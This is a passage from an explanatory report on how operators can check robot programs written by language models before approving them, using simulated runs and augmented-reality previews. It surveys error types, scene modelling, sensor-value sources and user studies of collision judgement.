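# Simulated runs and augmented-reality previews as alternatives to reading generated robot code

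## What is an operator asked to approve when a language model writes the robot's program?

A robot arm's program sets where its motorized joints move and when. For decades, trained engineers wrote these programs. Since about 2022, researchers have used large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, for much of this work. A person types a request in ordinary English, and the model writes the code. A mistake in that code can break a glass or trap a hand, so several of these systems have a person, the operator, decide whether the robot may run the program. In many places where such robots might work, such as laboratories and hospitals, the operator knows the task well but has never programmed a robot.

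Operators can read the code before they decide whether to approve it. They can also watch a preview, which is any rendering of what the program will make the robot do, shown before the robot moves. Whether watching a preview can replace reading the code depends on what generated programs are like and how they fail.

### From a request to a program

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for much later work. Its prompt names the functions the robot offers and gives worked examples, each pairing an English instruction with the code that carries it out. The new instruction goes at the end, and the language model continues by writing code for it. Before the code runs, a filter rejects anything that tries to load other software or run arbitrary text as code. The filter protects the computer but does not restrict where the arm goes.

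The functions in the prompt are primitives, which are ready-made robot functions, such as "pick" or "move to", that the generated program calls. A primitive can do much more than its name suggests. *ChatGPT for Robotics* (Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of `move_to(x, y, z)`, a single call that can set off a motion planner, an obstacle-avoidance routine and a drone's motor commands. The models tested in *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also write programs that state where the gripper should be and leave the joints to a planner or an inverse-kinematics solver (a routine that finds joint angles to put the gripper there).

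For the request "put the cup on the tray", a program of this kind might look like this:

```python
cup = find("cup")
if cup is None:
    sweep_arm_along("shelf")
    cup = find("cup")
pick(cup)
move_above("tray", 0.10)
while wrist_force() < 15:
    move_down(0.002)
open_gripper()
```

`find` runs an object detector on the image from the wrist camera and returns a position, or nothing if it detects no cup. The two indented lines are a branch, a part of a program that runs only if some condition holds. If `find` returns nothing, they sweep the arm along the shelf to give the camera new views and run the detector again. The arm then picks up the cup, carries it to a point 10 cm above the tray (lengths in the code are in metres) and lowers it in 2 mm steps until the wrist force sensor reads 15 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.5 kg object. Then the gripper opens.

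Loops that wait on a sensor, like the last one, are common in current generated code. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,500 simulated episodes in which a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs code by itself) controlled an arm. In half of them, the agent wrote and ran a program that used sensor readings to correct or stop a motion. One such program ended a descent when the measured force changed by more than a set amount.

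The operator approves the program after the model writes it and before the robot runs it. Vemprala and colleagues recommend that the user check the code, by reading or simulating it, and send comments back to the model until the code is good enough to run on the robot. In *RoboCritics*, Kim, White and colleagues (2026) built a similar process into a web interface for a small industrial arm, where the user watches a simulated run, asks for changes and then releases the program to the arm. The operator also can't rely on the program's own safeguards. Chu and colleagues caution that the force limits and stopping conditions their agents wrote may be missing or wrong, and some of their failed runs included motions that would have hit the table. For physical robots, they want separate software to enforce limits regardless of what the program contains.

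Approving a program makes most sense when the whole program exists before the robot moves, as the cup program does. The agents in *OpenRUA* write a short program, run it, look at the result and write another, sometimes over hundreds of turns. Because no complete program exists before the arm starts moving, an operator would have to approve each short program or approve the agent itself, which is a different decision.

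### Why the text is hard to judge

Anyone who reads the code slowly can spot some faults. Fu and colleagues show a program that a small model wrote to stack a red cube on a green one. The program looks up both positions, moves the gripper to a point 5 cm above the green cube and opens the gripper, but it never picks up the red cube. On a real arm, that model stacked the cubes in 3 of 25 attempts.

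A reader who knows no robotics could find the missing step but would have little chance of checking the numbers. The line that moves the gripper contains the group `(0, 0, 1, 0)`, which encodes a half-turn that points the gripper down; with the 1 at the front, it would point at the ceiling. The 5 cm was also a guess, since the right height depends on the size of the cubes, and after further training the model calculated it from their measured sizes. Positions are hard to check too, because a coordinate has meaning only relative to an origin and a set of axes, called a frame, and the origin may be the robot's base, its camera or a corner of the table. A height of 0.10 measured from the tray is a different place from a height of 0.10 measured from the base.

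The code leaves out much of what an operator cares about. `move_above("tray", 0.10)` sets where a motion ends, but a planner works out the route when the program runs, including whether the elbow passes high or low and how close it comes to the shelf. Kim and colleagues point out that collisions and excessive joint speeds arise in the motion, where checking the code cannot catch them. Their software therefore examines the execution trace, the time-stamped record of positions, speeds and events from one run of the program.

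The code also does not show the detector's output. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes perception in generated programs as "trusted, not verified", meaning that the program uses whatever position it receives without checking it. An operator reading `pick(cup)` cannot tell whether `find` has located the cup or the sugar jar beside it.

A reader can miss even a simple logic error. *Robo-Instruct* (2024) contains four faulty programs for a mobile robot, three of them with faults that people recognise easily. In the fourth, the robot collects toys from room to room but, on one return to the living room, does not put down the toy it is holding. The program works with two rooms, but in a third room the robot tries to pick up another toy with its hand full.

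### Three kinds of preview

A motion playback previews a program by animating the planned joint positions, without computing forces or friction. To draw anything besides the arm, it needs a scene model, the computer's record of which objects are present and where. For the cup program, the operator would see the arm reach to where the scene model places the cup, close its gripper, swing over to the tray and descend. The cup moves with the gripper because the animation attaches it, so a firm grip and a poor one look the same. Because the playback computes no forces, `wrist_force()` has no value to return during the descent, and the software must either stop the arm at a height someone has chosen or let the cup sink through the tray.

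A simulated dry-run executes the program itself on a virtual robot in a physics simulator, software that computes how bodies move, touch and slide. The `while` loop therefore does run. When the virtual cup meets the virtual tray, the simulator computes a contact force, and the gripper opens once that force reaches 15 newtons. The operator might see the cup slip on the way or tip over at the end. If the scene model has a cup in plain view, `find` succeeds at once and the operator never sees the sweep along the shelf.

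An augmented-reality (AR) overlay, which some papers call mixed reality, is a preview that a headset, phone or tablet draws over the operator's view of the real workspace. The operator watches a virtual arm reach among the real bottles on a shelf, and can notice if its forearm passes through a bottle that is missing from the scene model. The preview depends on registration, the alignment of the virtual robot's coordinates with those of the real workspace. If registration is off by 3 cm, a correct program can appear to miss the cup, or a wrong one can appear to grasp it. The motion shown may come from a playback or a dry-run, and this affects what the operator can learn about the descent.

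### What goes wrong in generated programs

Chen and Huang (2024) made an early attempt to list the errors in *Forgetful Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT, Bard and LLaMA-2 to program an arm to pick up a measuring cylinder, pour its contents into a beaker and put the cylinder back. Each model had ten tries, and all thirty programs failed. Some had interpretation errors, such as an undefined function, an unclosed bracket or a missing library, which stop the code from running. Execution errors, where the code runs but the task fails, were more common. Models invented dimensions for objects although the prompt gave the true ones (hence "forgetful"), or added steps that ruined the task, such as opening the gripper over the beaker while it still held the cylinder. When Chen and Huang supplied functions to look up the true numbers and repeated the main constraints in the request, between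 40% and 70% of the programs succeeded, depending on the model. They also called for a preview tool, because execution errors become apparent only when the outcome is bad. *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (2023) had already distinguished programs that run correctly in a simulator but still fail the task.

Those models are long out of date, and code that will not run has since become rare. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write and revise programs for fiddly simulated tasks such as plugging in a USB-C connector or hanging a wrench on a hook. Program bugs caused 3% of the failures in the first drafts and none after two rounds of revision. The most common failure across all the final programs, at 49%, was an object in the wrong place, and in 93% of those cases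 the program finished without an error message. So nearly half of the remaining failures would look like success from the program's output alone. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) also point out in their survey, *When the World Is the Test Suite*, that an arm can complete every intended motion and leave the task undone.

A mistake in a robot program often shows up only at a later step. In the wrench task, one agent kept rewriting the final reach because that was where the hand missed, but the fault was an earlier wrong estimate of where the wrench's ring was. An operator who watches a run may likewise see the miss but not the error that caused it.

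Estimates of shape and position also matter a great deal in *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which set agents 90 simulated puzzles with tight clearances. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 86% when it could read the exact state of the simulator and try motions out first, and 43% when it had only its own sensors and a single attempt. *RoboARC* attributes 5% of the failed attempts in the sensor-only condition to perception, 25% to planning and 38% to execution. The 5% figure understates the role of perception, because a misjudged shape is counted under the problem it led to, such as a collision or a slipping grip. The agents' best position estimates were typically within 1.5 mm, but their estimates of a part's extent were typically off by 14 mm on the worst side.

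If the system misreads the scene, a real arm can push hard against objects. In one trial in *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), the agent mistook a rectangular opening for the square one and pushed a block against it with increasing force until the arm's protective stop triggered. In another, the detector returned the wrong ring, and the arm came down on a rod and pressed it into the table.

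Generated programs still contain invented numbers, but in a subtler form. The error analysis in *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) has a class for poor code design, such as a size filter or a range of grip widths that is fixed in the code and does not suit the object. Its other named classes are perception errors, contact errors (a slip, a push that stops short, an object that tips when released) and incomplete logic, where the program lacks a step or check the situation requires.

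Chu and colleagues sorted 413 failed episodes and found that 98 involved a success criterion that the instruction left out or contradicted. In 14 of these, the agent pulled a drawer open by 62 to 136 mm, but the benchmark required more than 140 mm. The code did what the agent intended. An operator who knows what the drawer is for may well be a better judge of such a result than a programmer.

The shares in these studies can't be compared directly because one team counts failed objects, another counts failed attempts and a third counts whole episodes. But the same kinds of error recur across the studies, and each has a counterpart in the cup program.

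| Kind of error | In the cup program |
|---|---|
| Code that does not run | A misspelt `find` stops the program at the first line |
| Wrong number | `0.02` for `0.002`: the cup comes down in 2 cm steps and strikes the tray |
| Missing or extra step | `open_gripper()` also stands before the descent, and the cup drops 10 cm |
| Misread scene | `find` returns the position of the sugar jar |
| Contact that goes differently | The cup slips in the grip, or tips over on release |
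| Case the program does not cover | The second look fails too, and `pick` receives no position (the program above has this fault) |
| Misread request | The cup lands in the middle of the tray, and the operator wanted it at the edge |

Which of these can an operator see in a preview, before the robot has touched anything?

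## How is generated code turned into a preview?

To make a preview, the software needs a model of the scene and a virtual robot for the program to move. It records the robot's joint angles at each moment of the motion and draws the result. An operator can spot a fault in the preview only if the software has computed and drawn it.

### Building the scene model

The simplest scene model is a handwritten file. Kim and colleagues load theirs from a JSON file (plain text with labelled values) that gives each object's name, position, size and orientation. The language model also receives fixed information about the scene when it writes the program. If someone has moved the cup since then, the program and the preview both send the arm to the old position, so the preview doesn't reveal the error. Kim and colleagues list the hard-coded scene among their system's limitations. Such a file suits a factory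 cell where a clamp holds each part in the same spot, but on a kitchen table it goes out of date whenever someone adds or moves an object.

Cameras can supply the scene model instead. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) starts from a map that the robot's own perception software produces. For each object, the map holds a written description, cut-out images and a point cloud, which is a set of measured points on the visible surface. To get a complete 3D shape, the software either searches a large library of 3D models for a match, rejecting any whose size is far off, or generates a new shape from the images. For a scene of about 30 objects, the search took about 5 minutes on an ordinary workstation, and generation took about an hour with a powerful graphics card. The search finds only rough matches. In one scene, it used a pickup truck for a van. That hardly matters if the robot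 only has to drive up to the vehicle, but if it has to grip a cup, the model of the cup needs an accurate handle.

Next, the software puts each shape where the point cloud is. Standard alignment methods often failed on the noisy points, so Gauthier and colleagues use one that assumes every object stands level and scales it without changing its proportions. A bottle leaning against a wall would therefore appear upright in the preview.

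A realistic picture can also be a poor model for physics. Sun, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Fidelity Digital Twin for Robotic Manipulation Based on 3D Gaussian Splatting*, reconstruct a desk within minutes from a few colour images. Their method represents the scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs, each with its own position, shape and opacity. The blobs merge into convincing surfaces on screen, but the cloud also contains stray clusters in mid-air and a faint haze near reflective edges, which a physics engine would treat as obstacles.

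Sun and colleagues clean the cloud in three passes. They delete blobs that are nearly transparent or stretched into needles, keep only the largest connected cluster of each object and of the background, and then wrap the remaining points in a closed surface that the physics engine can use. The second pass could also remove real things. If the cameras caught a thin cable only in fragments, the fragments would be deleted with the stray clusters, and the virtual arm would move through the space where the cable hangs.

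### Running the program on a virtual arm

The generated program can stay the same in the preview and on the real robot if the software swaps what lies beneath the primitives. Here is a simplified version of one primitive from the cup program:

```python
def move_above(name, height):
    x, y, z = scene.top_of(name)
    goal = solve_ik(x, y, z + height)
    path = planner.plan(arm.angles(), goal, scene)
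    arm.follow(path)
```

The name `arm` refers to the virtual arm during a preview and to the real arm after approval. The function's first line looks up the tray in the scene model. The second calls the inverse-kinematics solver, which often has more than one possible solution. A typical six-joint arm can reach the same gripper pose in up to eight ways, and a seven-joint arm in infinitely many, as a person can keep a palm flat on a table and still raise the elbow. The solver picks one, and the next motion starts from that joint configuration. Sometimes there is no solution because the point is out of reach, although in the code its coordinates look no different from those of a reachable point.

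Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, had a language model write programs in RAPID, the robot maker ABB's programming language. Their software uploads each program to RobotStudio, ABB's simulator, runs it and returns the diagnostics to the model for correction. The simulated runs exposed faults that checks on the program's text and meaning could not catch: placement targets that the arm could not reach, suction cups that released a part at the wrong height, and recovery motions that depended on how the joints were configured. An expert still had to set up the process and supervise at the end.

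The third line of `move_above` calls the motion planner, which checks possible routes for collisions against the scene model. Many planners search partly at random. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, who built an AR system at Brown University, note in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (2019) that repeating a request would very probably produce a different trajectory. The software therefore has to save the trajectory the operator watched and send that one to the robot. In *ERUPT* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2025), an open toolkit for AR previews, the button that starts the real arm sends the planned trajectory from the preview.

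Some previews check whether a step works without modeling joint motion. Gauthier and colleagues give each skill a few conditions. To pick something up, for example, the robot must be near it and have a free hand. The skill succeeds if its conditions hold; otherwise, the plan stops with an error message. This check would catch the mistake when the toy-collecting robot from the previous section reaches for another toy with its hand full, but it can't show whether the fingers fit around the toy.

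### Recording the run and drawing it

While the virtual arm moves, the software records the execution trace. In Kim and colleagues' system, each entry holds the joint angles, the position and orientation of every link, the distances between links, and the time. The software calculates speeds by comparing neighbouring entries. If the gripper moves 30 mm in 20 milliseconds, its speed is 1.5 metres per second, and the system warns that this is above the recommended 1 metre per second.

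The software draws the run by going through the entries one by one and placing each part of the arm accordingly. A description file supplies the parts' shapes and the joints that connect them. Kim and colleagues' system displays the result in a web page, where the user can replay it, and then sends the same joint states to the real arm.

Kim and colleagues' system executes the generated program, but it produces what this report calls a motion playback, because an inverse-kinematics solver computes the motion without forces. The trace doesn't record force either. The researchers also hard-coded the grips as simple actions that don't depend on the object's shape.

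### A physics dry-run: SHRIMP

In a physics simulator, an object moves only if something pushes, pulls or drops it. At each time step, a controller sets the torque of every joint motor. The simulator adds gravity and contact forces, calculates how everything accelerates, moves it all slightly and repeats the process.

In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a dry run of this kind for two seven-joint Franka arms with three-fingered grippers, and 35 people used it to plan kitchen tasks. The user has a camera locate the objects on the table before typing a request, such as to clear everything into a box. The language model, GPT-5.1, receives the robot's configuration, the list of primitives, the objects' positions and the request, and returns a sequence of primitives. This sequence is much more limited than the cup program because it has no loops or branches. The larger primitives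 are made up of smaller ones. A `pick`, for example, consists of two moves, a grasp and three more moves. Generating a plan can take up to a minute and a half, mostly for long requests.

Before the simulation starts, the software corrects some faults in the plan. If the gripper would close too far from its object, the software replaces the language model's coordinates with those from the camera. It adds a retreat where the two hands would come too close together, and raises the path where an arm, or the object it carries, would hit something. The preview therefore doesn't show some of the language model's mistakes.

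The simulator is Isaac Sim, made by the chip company NVIDIA. Schroder and colleagues use one layer of control software for the real and the simulated arms, so both get their joint angles from the same inverse-kinematics solver and their torques from the same type of controller. In its common form, the controller's rule for each joint is

torque = K_P × (target angle − actual angle) − K_D × joint speed

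plus corrections for other forces on the arm. K_P works like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint to its target, and K_D damps the motion.

Schroder and colleagues had to compensate for the remaining differences between the real and simulated arms. A real Franka arm automatically cancels its own weight, so they added that correction to the simulated one. The simulation updates about 200 times a second, whereas the real arms update 1,000 times and the grippers 500 times, so the team raised K_P to make the simulated arm respond like the real one. But K_P also determines how hard an arm pushes when something blocks it. A joint stuck one degree short of its target receives more torque in the simulation than on the real arm, so a match in free motion doesn't guarantee a match in contact. The real grippers don't accept torque commands, so the software approximates torque control by varying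 the share of time the motors have power.

One camera that measures colour and depth, together with an image detector called YOLO11, supplies the object positions to both the simulator and the planner. The virtual bowl therefore appears exactly where the plan expects it, even if the detector got the real bowl's position wrong. The detector was also sensitive to light. The study took place beside a large window, and the team kept adjusting the blinds so that the detector could still find the objects.

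Schroder and colleagues also chose the grasp points by hand, at fixed offsets from each object's centre, to make the grasps consistent. A dry-run with these objects therefore can't show whether software could find a good hold on a new one, but it does show what happens after the grasp. If an arm releases a bowl over the edge of the box, the user can see whether the bowl lands inside or falls off the side. A playback doesn't simulate gravity, so the bowl would stay wherever the animation left it. Users can also step through the plan one primitive at a time, which helps them find the step that went wrong.

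### Drawing the robot over the real workspace

An AR overlay needs the same joint angles as a preview on a screen, plus a way to put the virtual arm in the right place. In the Brown system, which doesn't use generated code, the wearer sets the goal by moving a virtual gripper with hand gestures. MoveIt, a widely used motion planner, computes a route and sends it wirelessly to a Microsoft HoloLens headset as a list of joint angles with time stamps. The headset stores a 3D model of the robot, a two-armed Baxter, and draws it in the listed poses over the wearer's view of the real one. The wearer says "move" to approve the motion or asks for another.

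The planner gives positions in the robot's coordinates, while the headset draws in its own. Registration connects them with a rigid transform:

p_headset = R · p_robot + t

Here p_robot is a point in the robot's coordinates, R is a rotation and t is a shift. The transform is rigid, meaning it keeps all lengths and angles, so the virtual arm stays as long as the real one. Six numbers define it, three for the rotation and three for the shift. In the Brown system, the wearer sets them by hand. When the program starts, a life-size virtual robot appears, and the wearer grabs and turns it until it covers the real one.

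An error in the translation t moves the whole virtual robot by the same amount. An error in the rotation R moves points more the farther they are from the centre of that rotation. If R is wrong by an angle θ, a point at distance d from the centre moves by 2d·sin(θ/2), which for small angles is almost exactly d × θ, with θ in radians. An error of one degree (0.01745 radians) therefore moves a point 1.5 m from the centre by 1.5 × 0.01745 = 0.026 m, or 26 mm.

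If a wearer lines up the robot's base perfectly but gets its rotation wrong by one degree, the previewed gripper will appear 26 mm from its true place at a reach of 1.5 m, about a third of the width of an 80 mm cup. At half a metre, the error would be only 9 mm. A shift error of 5 mm could increase the 26 mm to 31 mm. It is therefore better to check alignment at the gripper with the arm stretched out, because the base can look right when the rotation is wrong.

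The alignment also drifts over time, because the headset estimates its own position from cameras and motion sensors and that estimate shifts. Rosen and colleagues noticed a drift of several centimetres over long use. They considered printed tags that would let the headset realign itself continually, but chose the manual method because the headset had trouble tracking complicated or shiny surfaces. Ngui and colleagues do use a printed marker. The wearer puts it on a tabletop that the headset has scanned, and the software places the robot's base there. In *Robot Programming with Augmented Reality* (2026), a person sets an anchor point at the base of the real robot. Both methods align the virtual robot at its base, so a small rotation error is hardest to notice there and displaces the gripper most.

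Once the arm is in place, designers must choose how to draw its motion. Rosen and colleagues considered a looping real-time animation, a continuous trail of every pose, a line that follows only the gripper, and a sparse trail of still poses. The line takes little computation to draw, but it leaves out the elbow, which can also hit things. The continuous trail was cluttered and slow to compute. They started with the animation because it put the least load on the headset, but early testers had to watch the loop several times to examine the whole motion. To test whether people could foresee collisions, they chose the sparse trail, with simplified arm models coloured from light to dark to show the direction.

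A trail lets the operator study the whole path at once, at their own pace, but it omits most of the timing. The 10 cm descent in the cup program might appear as one or two still poses, and the operator could easily miss when the gripper opens. Ngui and colleagues animate the arm instead. Errors in generated programs often concern the order of steps, so an animation seems the better choice, perhaps with a trail for checking clearances.

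Early systems that joined a language model to AR showed the user much less. Fang, Zieliński and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Waypoint Generation for Collaborative Robots using LLMs and Mixed Reality*, scanned a room, then marked the objects' solid boundaries and aligned the virtual scene with the real one by hand. The user pointed and asked for a program "between this stool and that stool". The language model wrote code that generated waypoints, which the headset showed as red spheres. The software treated the room as static. It used a simplified inverse-kinematics routine to test whether the arm could reach each point, but the real robot's controller planned the motion between them. The user therefore approved a series of positions with little evidence of where the arm's elbow would go.

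Newer systems give the user more to inspect and change. *MARCER* (2024) turns a spoken request, such as to move the groceries from the table to the shelves, into an action plan. The user can edit the plan, set virtual constraints and preview it on a virtual robot. *ERUPT* has no language model, but it connects the headset to the planner's scene model. If the wearer places a virtual box where a person will stand, the planner finds a route around it, though the obstacles must stay still. In *Automating Manual Tasks through Intuitive Robot Programming and Cognitive Robotics*, Kavousian, Tesic and colleagues (2026) propose combining speech, gestures and AR to review generated programs in factories, but they have not yet built a demonstrator.

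### Where the sensor readings come from

The system in *MARCER* (2025) produces trigger-action programs, in which the robot waits for an event and then responds. During a preview the event hasn't happened, so the software has to supply it. For the cup program, the software also has to supply a camera image for `find` and a force reading for `wrist_force()`, since the arm carrying the sensor hasn't moved. It must simulate each value, replay it from a real reading or invent it.

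| Source of the value | `find("cup")` | `wrist_force()` |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | The detector runs on a rendered image of the virtual scene | The physics engine computes the force between the virtual cup and the virtual tray |
| Replayed | The detector's result from a real image comes back | Readings from an earlier real run come back in order |
| Invented | Somebody types in a position | The software returns a constant, or a value from a rule such as "20 newtons at tray height" |

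The value made up for a force reading can change what the operator sees. The cup program's force loop, for example, ends at 15 newtons. If the reading is always 0, the loop never ends, and the virtual arm pushes the cup down through the tray. If it is always 20, the loop ends before the first step, and the gripper opens 10 cm too high, so the cup would hang in the air in a playback. The operator learns nothing about the program from either preview, because the program is the same in both cases.

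Replayed readings look more trustworthy because a real sensor produced them, but they don't change with what the virtual arm does. Suppose a folded towel 2 cm thick lay on the tray during the recording, and the force rose after about 40 steps, or 8 cm. If the software replays those readings for a bare tray, the virtual gripper opens with the cup 2 cm in the air, and the operator may reject a program that works.

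A simulated force responds to the robot's motion, which is the main reason to run a sensor loop in a physics simulator. How closely that force matches the real one depends on properties such as stiffness, which a camera image doesn't give.

Simulating `find` is hard because a detector may recognise a rendered cup either more or less easily than a real one in bad light. Many previews would avoid this by copying the cup's position from the scene model, so `find` would always succeed. Schroder and colleagues take real positions from the camera and reuse them for the whole simulated run, which is a form of replay. This works well as long as nobody moves anything on the table.

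The primitives in *SHRIMP* move, grasp, release, tilt and wait. None of them reads a sensor while the arm is moving, so the simulator never has to supply a mid-motion reading, as it would for the force loop. But many of the programs that Chu and colleagues examined do read sensors in mid-motion. A preview of such programs should mark every invented or replayed reading on the screen. Otherwise, the operator can't tell whether the arm stopped at the tray because the program worked or because someone typed in a reading that made it stop.

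## Do people judge a planned motion better when it is drawn over the real scene?

An operator who watches a preview has to work out what the arm will do among the real objects on the table. In *Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality*, Szafir (2019) uses the term "motion inference problem" for people's general difficulty in telling when, where and how a robot will move. An AR overlay should help because it shows the virtual arm among the real objects, so the operator doesn't have to match a picture on a screen to the scene. Several teams have tested this since 2017. None of their robots ran code from a language model, so the experiments measure how well people read a motion regardless of how it was planned.

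### Will the arm hit the blocks?

The experiment closest to an operator's task comes from Brown University, whose AR system the previous section described. Rosen and colleagues asked 32 people, aged 20 to 55, to judge whether a Baxter robot's arm would hit any of the blocks on a table. The arm hit blocks in 7 of the 14 recorded motions, but participants didn't know the proportion. Some blocks hid others, so nobody could see them all from one spot. Each participant judged all 14 motions with each of three interfaces and had to answer as quickly and accurately as possible.

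With the headset, participants saw a trail of still arm poses over the real table and could walk around it. On a monitor, they saw the same trail along with a 3D model of the robot and a point cloud of the blocks from a depth camera, and they turned the view with a mouse and keyboard. In the third condition, they had no preview and pressed a stop button if they thought the real arm would hit something as it moved.

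| | Headset overlay | Screen | No preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motions judged correctly | 76% | 66% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mean time per motion | 11.95 s | 19.39 s | not comparable |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 35 | 42 | 37 |
| Felt able to predict collisions (1–7) | 5.28 | 3.38 | 4.06 |

Guessing would give 50%, or 7 of the 14 motions. On average, people judged between 10 and 11 motions correctly with the headset, about 9 with the screen and between 8 and 9 without a preview. They therefore misjudged about a quarter of the motions even with the headset. Accuracy with the headset also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. A person one standard deviation below the headset average judged 57% of the motions correctly, which is worse than the average without a preview.

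The headset's lead over the screen was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the screen's lead over no preview was not (p = 0.065). A lead as large as the screen's would turn up about once in 15 such experiments even if the screen made no difference. The evidence for the screen is weak, and the order of the conditions makes it weaker. Everyone did the no-preview condition first, so participants had already watched the real arm start all 14 motions before they saw a preview. They may have remembered some of the motions or become better at the task. Rosen and colleagues alternated the order of the headset and the screen, and accuracy didn't depend on which came first. That supports the comparison between those two, but we can't tell how much of the gain over no preview came from practice.

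The Brown team published this experiment twice and gave different figures for the time saved. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017) gives a 62% reduction with the headset, while the 2019 article gives 38%. Both give the same mean times, 19.39 seconds with the screen and 11.95 seconds with the headset. The difference of 7.44 seconds is 38% of the screen's time and 62% of the headset's time. A reduction is normally a share of the original time, here the screen's, so 38% is the right figure. (It would also be right to say that people took 62% longer with the screen.) The "15% increase in accuracy" in the 2019 article's abstract is also relative, and corresponds to 10 percentage points.

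Some of the remaining errors may come from the headset, a first-generation HoloLens. Rosen and colleagues note in the preprint that it showed graphics only in a small part of the wearer's view and didn't hide virtual objects behind real ones. If the virtual forearm passed behind a block, the headset still drew it in front, so the wearer lost one of the main cues for judging which was nearer. Some participants also noticed that the overlay didn't always line up with the robot. Wrong answers had no consequences, and people who expect a real arm to strike a real object might look longer.

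### What the sensitivity scores add

The accuracy figures combine how well people can tell a collision from a near miss with how readily they answer "collides". Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. It uses two rates. The hit rate is the share of colliding motions that a person calls colliding, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe motions that the person also calls colliding. The sensitivity score is

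d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who catches 84% of the collisions and raises a false alarm for 16% of the safe motions has a d′ of 2.

Suppose a participant catches 6 of the 7 colliding motions and wrongly rejects 2 of the 7 safe ones. The rates are 86% and 29%, and d′ is 1.07 + 0.57 = 1.64. Someone who answers "collides" every time catches every collision but has a d′ of 0, because the two rates are equal. A perfect participant would have an infinite d′, so analysts slightly adjust rates of 0% and 100%. With seven motions of each kind, the usual adjustments give a perfect participant a d′ of about 3.

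On this scale, the headset scores 1.79, nearly twice the screen's 0.94, and the screen is barely ahead of no preview at 0.82. (The 2019 article gives 0.79 for no preview, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The headset's advantage therefore doesn't come from making people more or less cautious.

Rosen and colleagues considered false alarms a problem because each one would slow down the work. An operator deciding whether a generated program may run will usually worry more about a missed collision. They can catch more collisions by rejecting motions at the slightest doubt, and d′ can be used to estimate how many safe motions they would also reject. Under the theory's standard assumptions, a person who wants to catch 95% of collisions will also reject about 44% of the safe motions if they have the average headset score, and about 76% if they have the average screen score.

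Collisions should also be much rarer in practice than in the experiment. If 50 of 1,000 planned motions would hit something, the cautious headset wearer would stop 47 or 48 of them, but also about 420 of the 950 safe ones. About nine in ten rejections would be mistaken, and an operator who notices this may well start approving motions more readily. It therefore makes sense to have software measure the distances for simple collisions with known objects, and to have the operator judge what the software can't check.

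### Paths, ghost arms and danger zones

Other early experiments tested what an overlay should show. Michael Walker and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder had 60 people string beads in a fixed colour order for eight minutes while a small drone flew among the same six workstations. Participants had to move away when the drone came to their station. According to Wei (2019), in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, the researchers divided the participants evenly among five groups. Four groups saw different overlays, and the fifth wore the headset without graphics, so its weight and discomfort were the same for everyone.

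One overlay drew the drone's route as lines between spheres, with timers showing when the drone would reach and leave each sphere. Another sent an arrow ahead along the route. A third turned the drone into a large flying eye that looked towards its next destination, and a fourth put a radar-like map in the corner of the view. Participants worked significantly more efficiently with the first three than with no graphics, and the route with timers made the drone's intentions clearest. University of Colorado Boulder's *Augmented reality enhances robot collaboration* (2018) likewise reports that people completed the beadwork more efficiently when they could see the drone's upcoming flight path.

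Labels like the route's timers could improve the still trails from the previous section, which omit most of the timing. For example, a trail for the cup program could have a label where the gripper opens. But extra graphics can also get in the way. In an interview in VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, Szafir, who led the Boulder lab, says his team also tried virtual walls around the drone's future path, but dropped them because they cluttered the view and confused people in pilot tests.

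Gruenefeld, Prädel and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the ARm*, compared three overlays while people did a small mental task in a workspace they shared with a robot arm. Path drew the route of the arm's tip, Preview drew a virtual copy of the arm, and Volume drew a cylinder around the space the arm would need. People had to turn their heads significantly farther to understand the motion with Path and Preview than with Volume. They felt safest with Volume, and they let the arm come closer before moving away, without triggering the safety system that shuts the robot down. Schreiter, Tan and colleagues report in *Exploring Augmented Reality Visualizations for Communicating Robot Intent in Robotic Ultrasound* that participants in the 2020 experiment also predicted the arm's next motion most accurately with Volume.

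A plain cylinder did better than a virtual copy of the arm, although the copy is the more literal preview. People who share a workspace with a robot mainly need to know where not to put their hands, and a cylinder shows them that. An operator approving the cup program also needs to see which object the gripper goes to, how it tilts the cup and when it lets go, which a cylinder doesn't show. An overlay for approval might offer both, with the cylinder for checking clearances and the virtual arm for checking the task.

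Schreiter and colleagues tested six people with a robot arm that carried a mock ultrasound probe. They marked the probe's upcoming positions with spheres, arrows or full copies of the probe. Participants ranked the arrows first because they showed the direction of motion, and complained that the copies hid part of the real scene. Six participants are too few to settle the matter, but the complaint applies to any overlay with a solid virtual arm. If the virtual arm covers a bottle that the real arm is about to hit, the operator loses the main benefit of seeing the real scene.

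### Seeing the motion three seconds early

In the Brown experiment, people only judged motions. Macciò, Carfì and Mastrogiovanni (2022) tested whether an overlay helps people who work with the robot on the same task, in *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration*. At the University of Genoa, 12 people each built a wooden chair twice with a Baxter robot, taking about ten minutes each time. The robot fetched pieces and handed over tools in a fixed order of ten steps. In one session, the person wore a HoloLens 2 headset that showed a virtual Baxter carrying out each motion three seconds before the real one, and in the other they wore no headset. The researchers alternated which session came first.

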